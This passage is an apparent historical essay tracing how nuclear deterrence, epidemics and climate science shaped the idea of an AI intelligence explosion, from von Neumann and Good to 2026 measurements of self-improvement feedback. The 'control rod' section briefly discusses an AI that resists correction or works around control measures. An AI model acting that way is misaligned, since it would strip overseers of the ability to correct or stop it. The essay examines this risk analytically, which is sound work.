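# How nuclear, pandemic and climate risk shaped the idea of AI as a threat, and how computing shaped all four

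## Three older dangers, the computer, and how influence is shown

Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) are often discussed together as global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm to people worldwide. Governments and scientists worked on the first three for decades before many of them took AI seriously as a danger of the same size. During that time, people, methods and vocabulary passed between the fields, and all of them came to use the electronic computer, which weapons designers were among the first to use.

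Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable. It works only if a country can still strike back after being hit first, and if its enemy believes that it would. Strategists use the term "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or, in a wider sense, by racing to build more weapons.

Pandemic preparedness means planning for an outbreak whose date and pathogen nobody knows, through surveillance, stockpiles, exercises and models. Unlike nuclear deterrence, it has no opponent to threaten.

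Climate research is the oldest of these sciences. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out the basic principle of human-made warming in 1896, as Beard and Bronson recount in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023). He later told general readers that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth's surface by 4 degrees. Climate researchers now use climate models, which are computer programs that calculate the state of the atmosphere, and often of the oceans, from physical laws.

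The worry about AI is mostly about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an automated system whose actions matter to them. Some versions add the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would improve faster and faster. The worst outcomes would count as existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for threats of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The fear is older than the computer. Beard and Bronson trace the first mention of human extinction through self-improving machines to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* of 1863. That was 82 years before Hiroshima, which makes it hard to argue that the fear of AI came from the fear of the bomb.

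Most of the dates below come from Beard and Bronson, who organise their history around the Doomsday Clock. The Clock is a drawing in which the time left until midnight represents how close the world is to catastrophe.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. |
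| 1947 | The *Bulletin* prints the first Doomsday Clock, at seven minutes to midnight. |
| 1953 | The Clock moves to two minutes after the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests. |
| 1955 | Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warn that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. |
| 1972 | States conclude the Biological Weapons Convention. The Club of Rome publishes *The Limits to Growth*, with the first global systems models. |
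| 1983 | Carl Sagan and four colleagues publish their model of "nuclear winter", the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause. |
| 1988 | Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. |
| 2003 | The astronomer Martin Rees gives present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. |
| 2007 | The *Bulletin* adds climate change to the factors that set the Clock. |
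| 2020 | COVID-19 spreads worldwide. |
| 2023 | The Clock reaches 90 seconds to midnight, with disruptive technologies by now a third factor in its setting. |

### Los Alamos, Princeton and RAND

Many of the early links between these fields were made at a few American institutions. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, mathematicians had to calculate how shock waves travel. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton built one of the early electronic computers, which was used for defence work by day and was free for other research at night. Nils Aall Barricelli, a researcher with a theory about the origin of genes, arrived in January 1953 and worked the night shifts. He filled the machine's memory with numbers that copied themselves, mutated and competed for space over thousands of generations. The book chapter *From Idea to Reality* credits him with the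 first experiments in artificial evolution on a computer. RAND, a California research institute that grew out of a US Air Force project, employed nuclear strategists alongside mathematicians and economists, and its staff later devised methods for pooling expert forecasts.

John von Neumann had a part in all three places. He was born in Budapest in 1903. His academic career was squarely in mathematics, according to Bochner (1958) in *John von Neumann*. He joined the Institute for Advanced Study in 1933, and its *Of Historical Note* describes him as the youngest of its first professors. At Los Alamos he worked out the mathematics of the explosive lenses, the charges that squeeze the core of an implosion bomb, according to the encyclopedia biography *John von Neumann*. He also advised RAND, which named a computer, the JOHNNIAC, after him. With the economist Oskar Morgenstern he wrote the founding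 book of game theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the result also depends on what an opponent chooses. In October 1954 President Eisenhower named him to the Atomic Energy Commission, and he continued to chair the committee on intercontinental missiles. Halmos (1973), in *The Legend of John von Neumann*, listed meteorology, war and computing among the fields to which he had made important contributions.

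*John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir by a mathematician who was his friend for 25 years, explains how one of von Neumann's interests led to the next. Turbulence in fluids fascinated him in the mid-1930s, and he studied shock waves from the start of the war. The equations for both are non-linear, so effects do not simply add up, and in most cases no formula gives the answer. Instead, space and time have to be cut into small steps and each step calculated from the one before, which takes far more arithmetic than people can do by hand. So he turned to electronic computers and then to a general theory of automata, and he took up the nervous system at the start of that work on automata.

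The atmosphere is a fluid too, and his group used the same approach to produce its computer weather forecast in 1950. *Entangled histories* (Edwards, 2012) points out that the earliest global climate models also relied on numerical methods very similar to those of the weapons designers.

Of these lines of work, the theory of automata was the furthest removed from the bomb. By 1948 von Neumann had an abstract design for a machine that reproduces itself. *From Idea to Reality* describes its parts: a building unit that reads a tape of instructions and builds what the tape describes, a copying unit that duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit that coordinates the two. A machine given a tape describing itself builds a second machine, complete with its own tape. Errors in copying the tape pass to the offspring, so such machines could evolve, and von Neumann showed how a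 parent could have offspring capable of more complex tasks than its own. He wanted to use this as an engineering method for producing machines complex enough for hard problems. No computer of his time could run even the simplest version, which needed about 200,000 cells for a single machine and its tape.

### "Can We Survive Technology?"

In 1955 the magazine *Fortune* asked prominent Americans to picture the next 25 years. The June issue carried von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). The other contributors included the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren (Ellenberg, *Americans to Celebrate*, 2025).

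Since the eighteenth century, industry had made energy, control and communication cheaper and faster. Von Neumann argued that people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, over a larger area, because human reaction times and habits fix how long most undertakings take. While there was still somewhere to expand into, expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created. He called this spare room a safety factor and thought it was nearly gone: "literally and figuratively, we are running out of room."

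Von Neumann saw nuclear weapons as the climax of an existing trend. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small as military units, and better aircraft and communications alone might have made every country too small after 1945. The bomb made matters worse by its speed, because a minor invention could now decide a war before the other side had time to devise an answer. He saw "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium" between the two superpowers, so the co-founder of game theory did not, at least here, expect deterrence to sustain itself. He declined to say whether war would come before 1980. He had been less careful in private. Ulam recalled that after 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and Ulam wondered whether too formal a use of game theory had misled him.

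The later pages of von Neumann's essay, which Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints with a blogger's comments, discuss energy, automation and climate. A few favorable paragraphs on automation run from the governor on James Watt's steam engine to machines with 10,000 vacuum tubes that make only a few errors a day or week. Von Neumann expected such machines to take over industrial control, logistics and economic planning, and he called progress in handling information "explosive". But no machine in the essay acts against the people who run it, and although he was writing about technological danger, he did not mention his 1948 theory of self-reproducing automata, which included machines that make more capable machines.

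The climate troubled him more. Carbon dioxide from coal and oil, he wrote, might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He used this, along with the effect of dust from the eruption of Krakatoa, as evidence that small causes can change the climate and that people could therefore change it deliberately. He was not warning about emissions. Coloured matter spread on ice fields would make them absorb sunlight and melt, at a cost comparable to building the railways. The same knowledge would also serve for "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined", and because the atmosphere circulates, a measure in one region could disrupt another a quarter of the way round the globe. He thought this might bind nations together more tightly than the threat of nuclear war had done. He wrongly expected deliberate climate control within a few decades. Researchers mostly gave up the visionary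 projects in the mid-1970s, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*.

Von Neumann still refused to recommend banning any of this. He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that only a halt to all technical progress would reliably stop one dangerous branch. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and military secrecy, which tries to separate them, lasts perhaps five years. A ban would have to be worldwide, because anyone who broke it could use the forbidden technique to win a war. But an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could exist only after the world had settled its quarrels. Industrial civilisation would also not accept a ban. He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that fear would achieve this. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", for which he asked for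 patience, flexibility and intelligence.

His point about enforcement is the hardest to answer, but it is an argument only against perfect bans, which is less than he wanted to prove. Partial restraint can still make a big difference. President Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s; by Beard and Bronson's count, only ten have ever built them.

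The essay never mentions disease, though a pandemic would have been an excellent example of a danger that crosses borders on a crowded planet.

### Influence, common cause and analogy

The essay's similarity to today's concern about AI does not by itself show that it influenced that concern. Similarities like this are easy to find among the four dangers and can arise in several ways.

One is documented influence, a borrowing that leaves a trace: a citation, an acknowledgement, a person who moved between fields, or a method or institution that one field took over from another by name. Edwards gives the example of the networks and models that followed the radiation plume from the Fukushima reactor accident, which descend directly from systems for tracing fallout from weapons tests. A citation shows that an author knew a work, but the author may not have relied on it. A method in daily use is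 better evidence because the field's work depends on it.

Two fields can also resemble each other because a common cause outside them shaped both. Barricelli's evolving numbers and the defence calculations took no ideas from each other, but they ran on the same computer in Princeton, and what it could do shaped much of their form.

The remaining possibility is a later analogy, in which someone compares two risks after the fact. Such a comparison is not evidence of where an idea came from.

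The essay meets the test for documented influence on climate, but only modestly. The American Institute of Physics opens its history of climate modification with von Neumann's words, and scholars of geoengineering cite the *Fortune* article in their papers. They knew the essay and thought it worth quoting, but this does not establish that they got their ideas from it.

For AI, by contrast, the evidence consists of later analogies. A forum post, *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, quotes von Neumann's closing lines about patience and judgement and says they sound "an awful lot like" AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Another, *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, calls the essay "fairly described as being about global catastrophic risks from emerging technologies". The description is fair, though von Neumann did not use those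 terms. The same writer disagrees with him on a central point, hoping to speed up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Von Neumann's argument that the useful cannot be separated from the harmful seems to rule this out. Evidence of direct influence would be an early writer on AI risk who took the argument from *Fortune* and acknowledged it.

A conversation that Ulam recorded is a more promising source. It was about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The word "singularity" later became common in writing about superhuman AI, but Ulam's sentence is about technology in general and doesn't mention thinking machines.

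The essay is good evidence for the narrower claim that by 1955 one person who had worked on the bomb, the computer and the weather was treating nuclear weapons, automation and climate control as cases of a single problem.

### What historians have written

Historians came late to the subject of human extinction. Thomas Moynihan, who wrote *X-Risk* (2020), says in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* that he found hundreds of books on the apocalypse but none on the history of human extinction. He distinguishes an apocalypse, which delivers a moral judgement and usually leaves some conscious life elsewhere, from extinction, which has no meaning for anyone and after which the universe carries on without us. He argues that people could conceive of human extinction only after fossils had shown that species die out and scholars had learned to reason about chance,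 so he traces the idea to the Enlightenment. Émile Torres followed in 2023 with *Human Extinction*, a history of both the science and the ethics of the subject.

Beard and Bronson put the true foundation of the field much later, among scientists and philosophers during and shortly after the Second World War. They date the organised study of such risks, while Moynihan dates the idea, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Beard and Bronson write to give people who now work on existential risk lessons from the past. They treat nuclear weapons, the environment and new technologies largely one after another, but single out nuclear winter as a case where nuclear and environmental concerns intertwined. Their history follows warnings and campaigns. Edwards follows instruments and methods, and finds nuclear and environmental science linked decades earlier, in fallout monitoring and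 in the tracing of radioactive carbon through air, sea and living things.

A joint history therefore exists only in pieces, and no single work seems to follow people and methods through all four fields. The nuclear and climate parts fit together well because the same laboratories and calculations served both. Machine intelligence appears mainly towards the end, as one new technology among several. Pandemics are covered least. Beard and Bronson mention biological weapons and COVID-19 but give disease no section of its own.

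## Runaway growth: chain reactions, epidemics and the intelligence explosion

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. A person with an infectious disease may pass it to several others, who pass it on in turn. Such a process grows until something stops it if each event causes more than one further event on average, and dies out if the average is below one. Several writers on machine intelligence have asked whether ideas, or improvements to machines, can multiply in the same way.

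For neutrons, physicists call this average the multiplication factor, k. A chain reaction sustains itself when k reaches 1 (it is then "critical") and grows when k exceeds 1 ("supercritical"). Epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people whom one case infects in a wholly susceptible population. If N is the starting number, the expected number after n generations is

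N × kⁿ

Suppose two blocks of uranium each contain 1,000 free neutrons, and k is 0.99 in the first and 1.01 in the second. After a few generations the blocks would be hard to tell apart. After 100, the expected number of neutrons is 366 in the first and 2,705 in the second. After 1,000, it is practically zero in the first and about 21 million in the second.

In an outbreak with an R0 of 2.5, a single case leads to about 98 new cases in the fifth generation and about 9,500 in the tenth. The formula overstates the later generations because more of the people each patient meets have already had the disease. Once 60 per cent of a well-mixed population is immune, each case infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other person on average, and the number of new cases stops rising. The chain reaction in a bomb also stops itself, because the energy it releases blows the fuel apart.

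### The mathematics of multiplying neutrons

In 1944 the philosopher David Hawkins and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, both at Los Alamos, worked out how much chance can make a chain reaction vary around its average. Their paper, *Theory of Multiplicative Processes*, starts from the probabilities that a neutron produces no neutrons, one, two or more in the next generation. It assumes that every new neutron has the same probabilities and that the neutrons do not affect each other. It combines these probabilities into a single function, f(x) = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + ..., where p₀ is the probability of no offspring, p₁ of one, and so on. Applying f n times in succession gives a new function whose coefficients are the probabilities for the nth generation. The formula above follows from this, and Hawkins and Ulam called it intuitively obvious.

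They also showed that a chain's probability of eventually dying out is the smallest non-negative solution of f(x) = x. For a subcritical chain that solution is 1, so the chain is certain to die out. For a supercritical chain it is less than 1 but usually more than 0, so the chain can still die out.

The same equation applies to the outbreak with an R0 of 2.5. If all cases are equally infectious and the number of people each one infects varies only by luck (a Poisson distribution), an outbreak that starts with one person has about an 11 per cent chance of dying out without intervention. If some cases are much more infectious than others, the chance can be far higher. It is 40 per cent for a geometric distribution, which belongs to the family that Hawkins and Ulam solved exactly. They also warned of "enormous" fluctuations in supercritical systems, where the chance of ending up with several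 times more neutrons than expected does not shrink towards zero as the generations pass.

Hawkins and Ulam described neutrons in biological terms, including "offspring", "mortality" and "procreative powers". Their mathematics, now known as the theory of branching processes, applies to anything whose descendants multiply independently. Reactors and epidemics are alike because they share this structure, so the biological terms don't show that Hawkins and Ulam borrowed from the study of disease. *Neutron Branching Processes*, later published by RAND, examined the chance that a chain reaction dies out in a reactor just above critical size.

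### Chicago Pile-1

The formula includes the number of generations but not how long each one lasts. The first man-made chain reaction shows why that duration matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had also contributed to a 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks, retells the story in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. He wanted to explain a simple process before turning to self-improving AI.

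By 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team had built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Each added layer raised k, because a neutron then had more chances to hit uranium before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57, so the team held the reaction down with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, while they added layer 57. They then drew one rod out six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off.

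Theory predicts this levelling off for a subcritical pile with a steady supply of stray neutrons. The count settles at the number supplied per generation divided by (1 − k), so it is ten times the supply when k is 0.9 and a hundred times when k is 0.99. At k = 1 the count no longer settles. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

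The pile's k was 1.0006, so the neutron count took about 1,155 generations to double. Those generations were slow because the reaction depended on delayed neutrons, the roughly 0.6 per cent of fission neutrons that come from the later decay of the fragments. The prompt neutrons, which fission releases directly, had a k of only 0.9946 and could not have sustained the reaction alone. Yudkowsky writes that if prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to push a rod back in.

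A bomb needs a chain reaction with short generations. According to the official American account of the project, in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, a pile would make a poor weapon partly because its slow neutrons take many microseconds to act, so the explosion would be feeble. Yudkowsky puts k in a nuclear explosion at perhaps 2.3, slightly less than the R0 of the outbreak above, but the outbreak takes weeks to grow because each generation lasts days.

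### Turing's supercritical machine

Eight years after the Chicago experiment, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the foundations of computing, applied the idea to minds. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he was answering Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, he wrote, a machine responds to an idea someone puts into it and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile of less than critical size, where it causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile.

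Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

Turing took the image of a supercritical machine and its technical terms directly from reactor physics, so the influence is documented. His argument depended little on it, though, and he described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument. The chain reaction he described was also one of ideas, so a supercritical machine would be inventive but need not be able to build a better machine. In this passage he treated supercriticality as something to achieve. He proposed programming something like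 a child's mind and then educating it. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, whereas Fermi understood his pile in detail.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the war, took the step from ideas to machines that build machines. The two men had discussed intelligent machines there, according to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In the lecture *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) proposed that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He said that whether it led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

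He gave the full argument in a paper that most writers date to 1965 and some to 1966. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The argument itself takes one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
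2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

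The third step is reasonable. If people managed to design the machine, and it is much better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless that work is already close to some limit. The fourth step needs a premise that Good did not state, that each improvement makes possible another at least as large. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called this the "proportionality thesis", and it amounts to saying that k is at least 1. Without it, every machine in the series could design a better one and the gains could still level off. If the first machine's successor is 10 points better on some scale of intelligence, the next one 5 points better, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 points.

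Good hinted at why he expected large returns. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it could probably be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. He was guessing at how much intelligence extra money buys, and his assumption was a strong one.

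Barrat points out that people who quote the paragraph usually leave out its last clause and the paper's opening sentence, both of which change its meaning. The opening sentence presents the machine as a way to save humanity. Barrat thinks Good had the arms race, pollution and war in mind, and Good himself wrote that such machines might solve problems created "by microbes and men". The last clause relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, which shows that Good did not think they would know how themselves. This is circular, because people would have to trust the machine's advice about how far to trust it.

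In 1998, when he was 82, Good changed his mind. He had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, but now he expected it. He explained why in a short third-person biography of himself, written for an award from a computing society. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years. In it Good recalled his opening sentence and suspected that "extinction" should now replace "survival". His reason was that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

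### Did "explosion" come from nuclear physics?

The evidence that chain reactions inspired Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is weak. Good wrote his paper during the Cold War and knew Turing, who had already compared thinking machines to a chain reaction in print, but the other documents suggest that the idea came from the study of the brain.

The passage of 1959 puts "explosion" in quotation marks and does not mention neutrons, piles or bombs, and neither does the famous paragraph of the later paper. The section headings of Good's paper are about communication, meaning, memory and "cell assemblies", the groups of neurons that the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed as the basis of thought. In a 1996 interview that Barrat reports, Good said that artificial neural networks had moved him to write it. He had evaluated one of the first, the Perceptron, for IBM. (Barrat dates IBM's request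 to 1960, but Good's lecture on perceptrons is from 1959, so his interest was probably older.)

The paper grew out of two talks, according to its acknowledgement, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes. Good gave one at a conference on biological communication at a neuropsychiatric institute in October 1962, and the other to electrical engineers in January 1963. He also thanks a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre that worked for the military. This connects Good to a defence institution but does not show where he found the word.

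"Explosion" was also an ordinary word for rapid growth. Von Neumann, for example, used "explosive" to describe progress in handling information. It is therefore possible but unproven that Good borrowed from Turing's pile. A letter or draft in which Good compared his idea to the pile would settle the question.

### Yudkowsky's three values of k

Good had called the intelligence explosion unquestionable. Nearly fifty years later, Yudkowsky asked how large the returns would be if an AI invested its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He used Fermi's pile to explain the question, but noted in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and wrote, "No argument by analogy is intended".

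He largely kept to this. He used the terms of reactor physics throughout his discussion, but his reasons for expecting a particular value of k came from elsewhere. He described three cases.

With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for linear improvements in performance, so an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself might gain only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first round gains 6.908 (natural logarithm). Reinvesting that raises the gain to 6.915, where it stays.

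If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as clever people reinvested what they produced, and machines might join them. No single AI would matter much compared with billions of people. Growth would speed up, perhaps until the economy doubled every month to every year, but people would have some time to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

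An "intelligence explosion" needs a prompt k well above 1, where "prompt" means that the AI can quickly use its gains to improve itself further, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky's main evidence was that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in ability. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves larger or faster brains. This second point is stronger than the evolutionary one, because the time natural selection took to improve brains is a poor guide to how hard engineers or AI systems would find it to improve a program. Yudkowsky himself called his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified".

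Yudkowsky found Fermi's pile most useful as an example of why understanding matters. Fermi knew how neutrons behave. If he had assumed that the neutron count would go on as before, or had added bricks to see what happened, he might have caused a disaster. Nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine, so Yudkowsky hoped only for rough answers, such as whether self-improvement can become critical.

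### Measuring the feedback

Economists have since begun to look for those rough answers in data. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, use the letter r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, better software increases research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before, even with a fixed stock of computers, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

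*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) presents a more general version. It measures algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so efficiency doubles when the power needed halves. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of each link in this loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Multiplying these elasticities gives the strength of the loop. The paper then adds the direct effect of past discoveries, which may make new ones easier or harder to find. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any extra people or computers.

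To put numbers into this, they rearranged the condition as a product of three terms:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They estimated that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes this term 1. It plays the same part as Eth and Davidson's r.
- The response of capabilities to efficiency is about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score.
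- The response of research effort to capabilities is the least certain term. For the product to exceed 1, it must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

A one-point rise on the index would therefore have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues used the speed-ups that AI engineers report to estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents. This puts the product at about 0.6, below the threshold of 1, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

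The result is sensitive to the estimates used. The tripling of efficiency comes from one estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole process. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which 9 per cent would exceed. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Counting this would make research effort grow faster, which would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers described the calibration in their July draft as "very loose" and said that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

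More direct evidence shows that researchers use AI heavily, but it is less clear that they are making discoveries faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic. They also cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer merges per day, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The chart does not show what the company gained from this spending.

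METR looked at output in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. A further 1 per cent gain took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. By then, AI agents had contributed only a little. This was a better test than a survey, but a contest over one small model may not represent a laboratory's research.

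### Do diminishing returns prevent an explosion?

The most common objection to Good is that discoveries get harder to make, and there is good evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. But a better AI can help to design the next one in a way that a better crop cannot. This feedback may or may not be strong enough to offset the growing difficulty, so diminishing returns do not settle whether an intelligence explosion would occur, though they do show that Good was wrong to say it "unquestionably" would.

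*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research. This is the boost that better AI gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. "Criticality" comes from nuclear physics and "reproduction number" from epidemiology, but the paper cites no work on reactors or epidemics, which suggests that by 2026 such terms were common enough to use without a source.

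His number and r differ from k and R0 because people keep doing research even when the feedback is weak.

| Number | What it measures | What happens below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| k | New neutrons per neutron | The chain reaction dies out |
| R0 | People infected per case, when everyone is susceptible | The outbreak dies out |
| r | Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research effort | Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer |
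| Burtsev's number | Later improvement that results from a small extra improvement | Progress continues, but the effect of the extra improvement fades |

So even a value below 1 can have a considerable effect. In Burtsev's illustrative model, feedback that always stays below the threshold still brings human-level AI forward by nearly three years and far more capable AI by 22 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, the time between the two shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. He chose these inputs to show the range of behaviour, not as forecasts.

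The length of a generation matters here, as it did in Chicago. Burtsev found that, however much effort goes into research, the feedback can't run faster than new systems incorporate the improvements. If his number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can at most double every six months. He also showed that separate laboratories can be supercritical together. Suppose each advance at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further advance there and, through copying, 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain growth alone, but together they produce 1.2 further advances for each one.

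A process that begins above 1 may also not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work and another part then limits overall progress. If training consists of two equally costly steps and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgement could have a similar effect. Such bottlenecks make unlimited growth doubtful, but a spurt could still be very large, and nobody knows where the limits are.

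### The control rod

Yudkowsky thought the comparison with uranium fails when it comes to control, because a rational agent that wants more resources would look for a way round an obstacle and a uranium pile does not. If someone pushes a cadmium control rod into the pile, the bricks do not push it out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. He therefore thought economics, which studies how agents respond to obstacles, was a better guide than physics.

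The point is sound, but as he acknowledged, it depends on the AI's goals and abilities. It is also separate from the question of growth, since a reactor just above critical is safe while its control rods work, and an AI well below critical could still resist correction. Diseases fall between reactors and AI. A virus has no goals, but variants that evade immunity outcompete those that don't, so an epidemic can adapt to the measures against it.

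People may also be unwilling to slow an intelligence explosion. Good feared this in 1998 and blamed international competition. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, expect that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and says that methods for securing and monitoring AI would matter much more if systems built their own successors.

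Anyone able to stop runaway growth also has to know when to act. Fermi had calculated the critical point in advance and used instruments to monitor the neutron count, and the delayed neutrons gave him minutes to act. In Burtsev's model, a system that has just crossed the threshold looks much like one that is merely improving quickly, so the speed of progress alone is not a reliable warning. He proposes measuring how much each improvement contributes to the next. The data for this are mostly missing. Cunningham and colleagues found almost nothing published on how much AI companies spend running models for their own research.

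## Accidental nuclear war and loss of control to machines

From the late 1950s, the officers who watched for a Soviet attack depended on computers for their information, whereas Fermi's team in Chicago had been able to watch its own neutron counter and push a rod back in to stop the reaction. SAGE, an American air-defence system built under the engineer Jay Forrester, fed radar data into large computers that tracked incoming bombers and guided fighters towards them. Missiles left much less time to respond than bombers. A Soviet intercontinental missile needed about 30 minutes to arrive, and the first American missile-warning radars could give about 15 minutes' notice. Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960) reported that data-processing equipment would calculate each missile's path and flash a warning to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command.

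These systems made it possible for a nuclear war to start because of a machine's error. Deterrence offers little protection against such a war, since the threat of retaliation can't discourage an enemy who isn't attacking.

### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, two months after that article appeared, the new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9 per cent. The radar had detected the rising moon. Its designers had not considered that its pulses were strong enough to reach the moon and return, which took 2.6 seconds. *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a technician who arrived at Thule later, explains that the angles and speeds of the echoes did not match those of missiles, but that the number of echoes swamped the computers.

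The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day, which made an attack on the United States unlikely. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* credits Brainerd Holmes, who had managed the radars' construction, with working out the cause from a description over the telephone. Engineers then added a device called the Moon Gater, which made the receivers ignore echoes from the moon.

Accounts differ on how frightened people were. *Time* describes bombers poised on runways, while other accounts describe staff calmly checking their equipment. McManus writes that the doors of NORAD's bunker in Cheyenne Mountain stayed locked for hours, but *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, says the bunker opened only in 1966.

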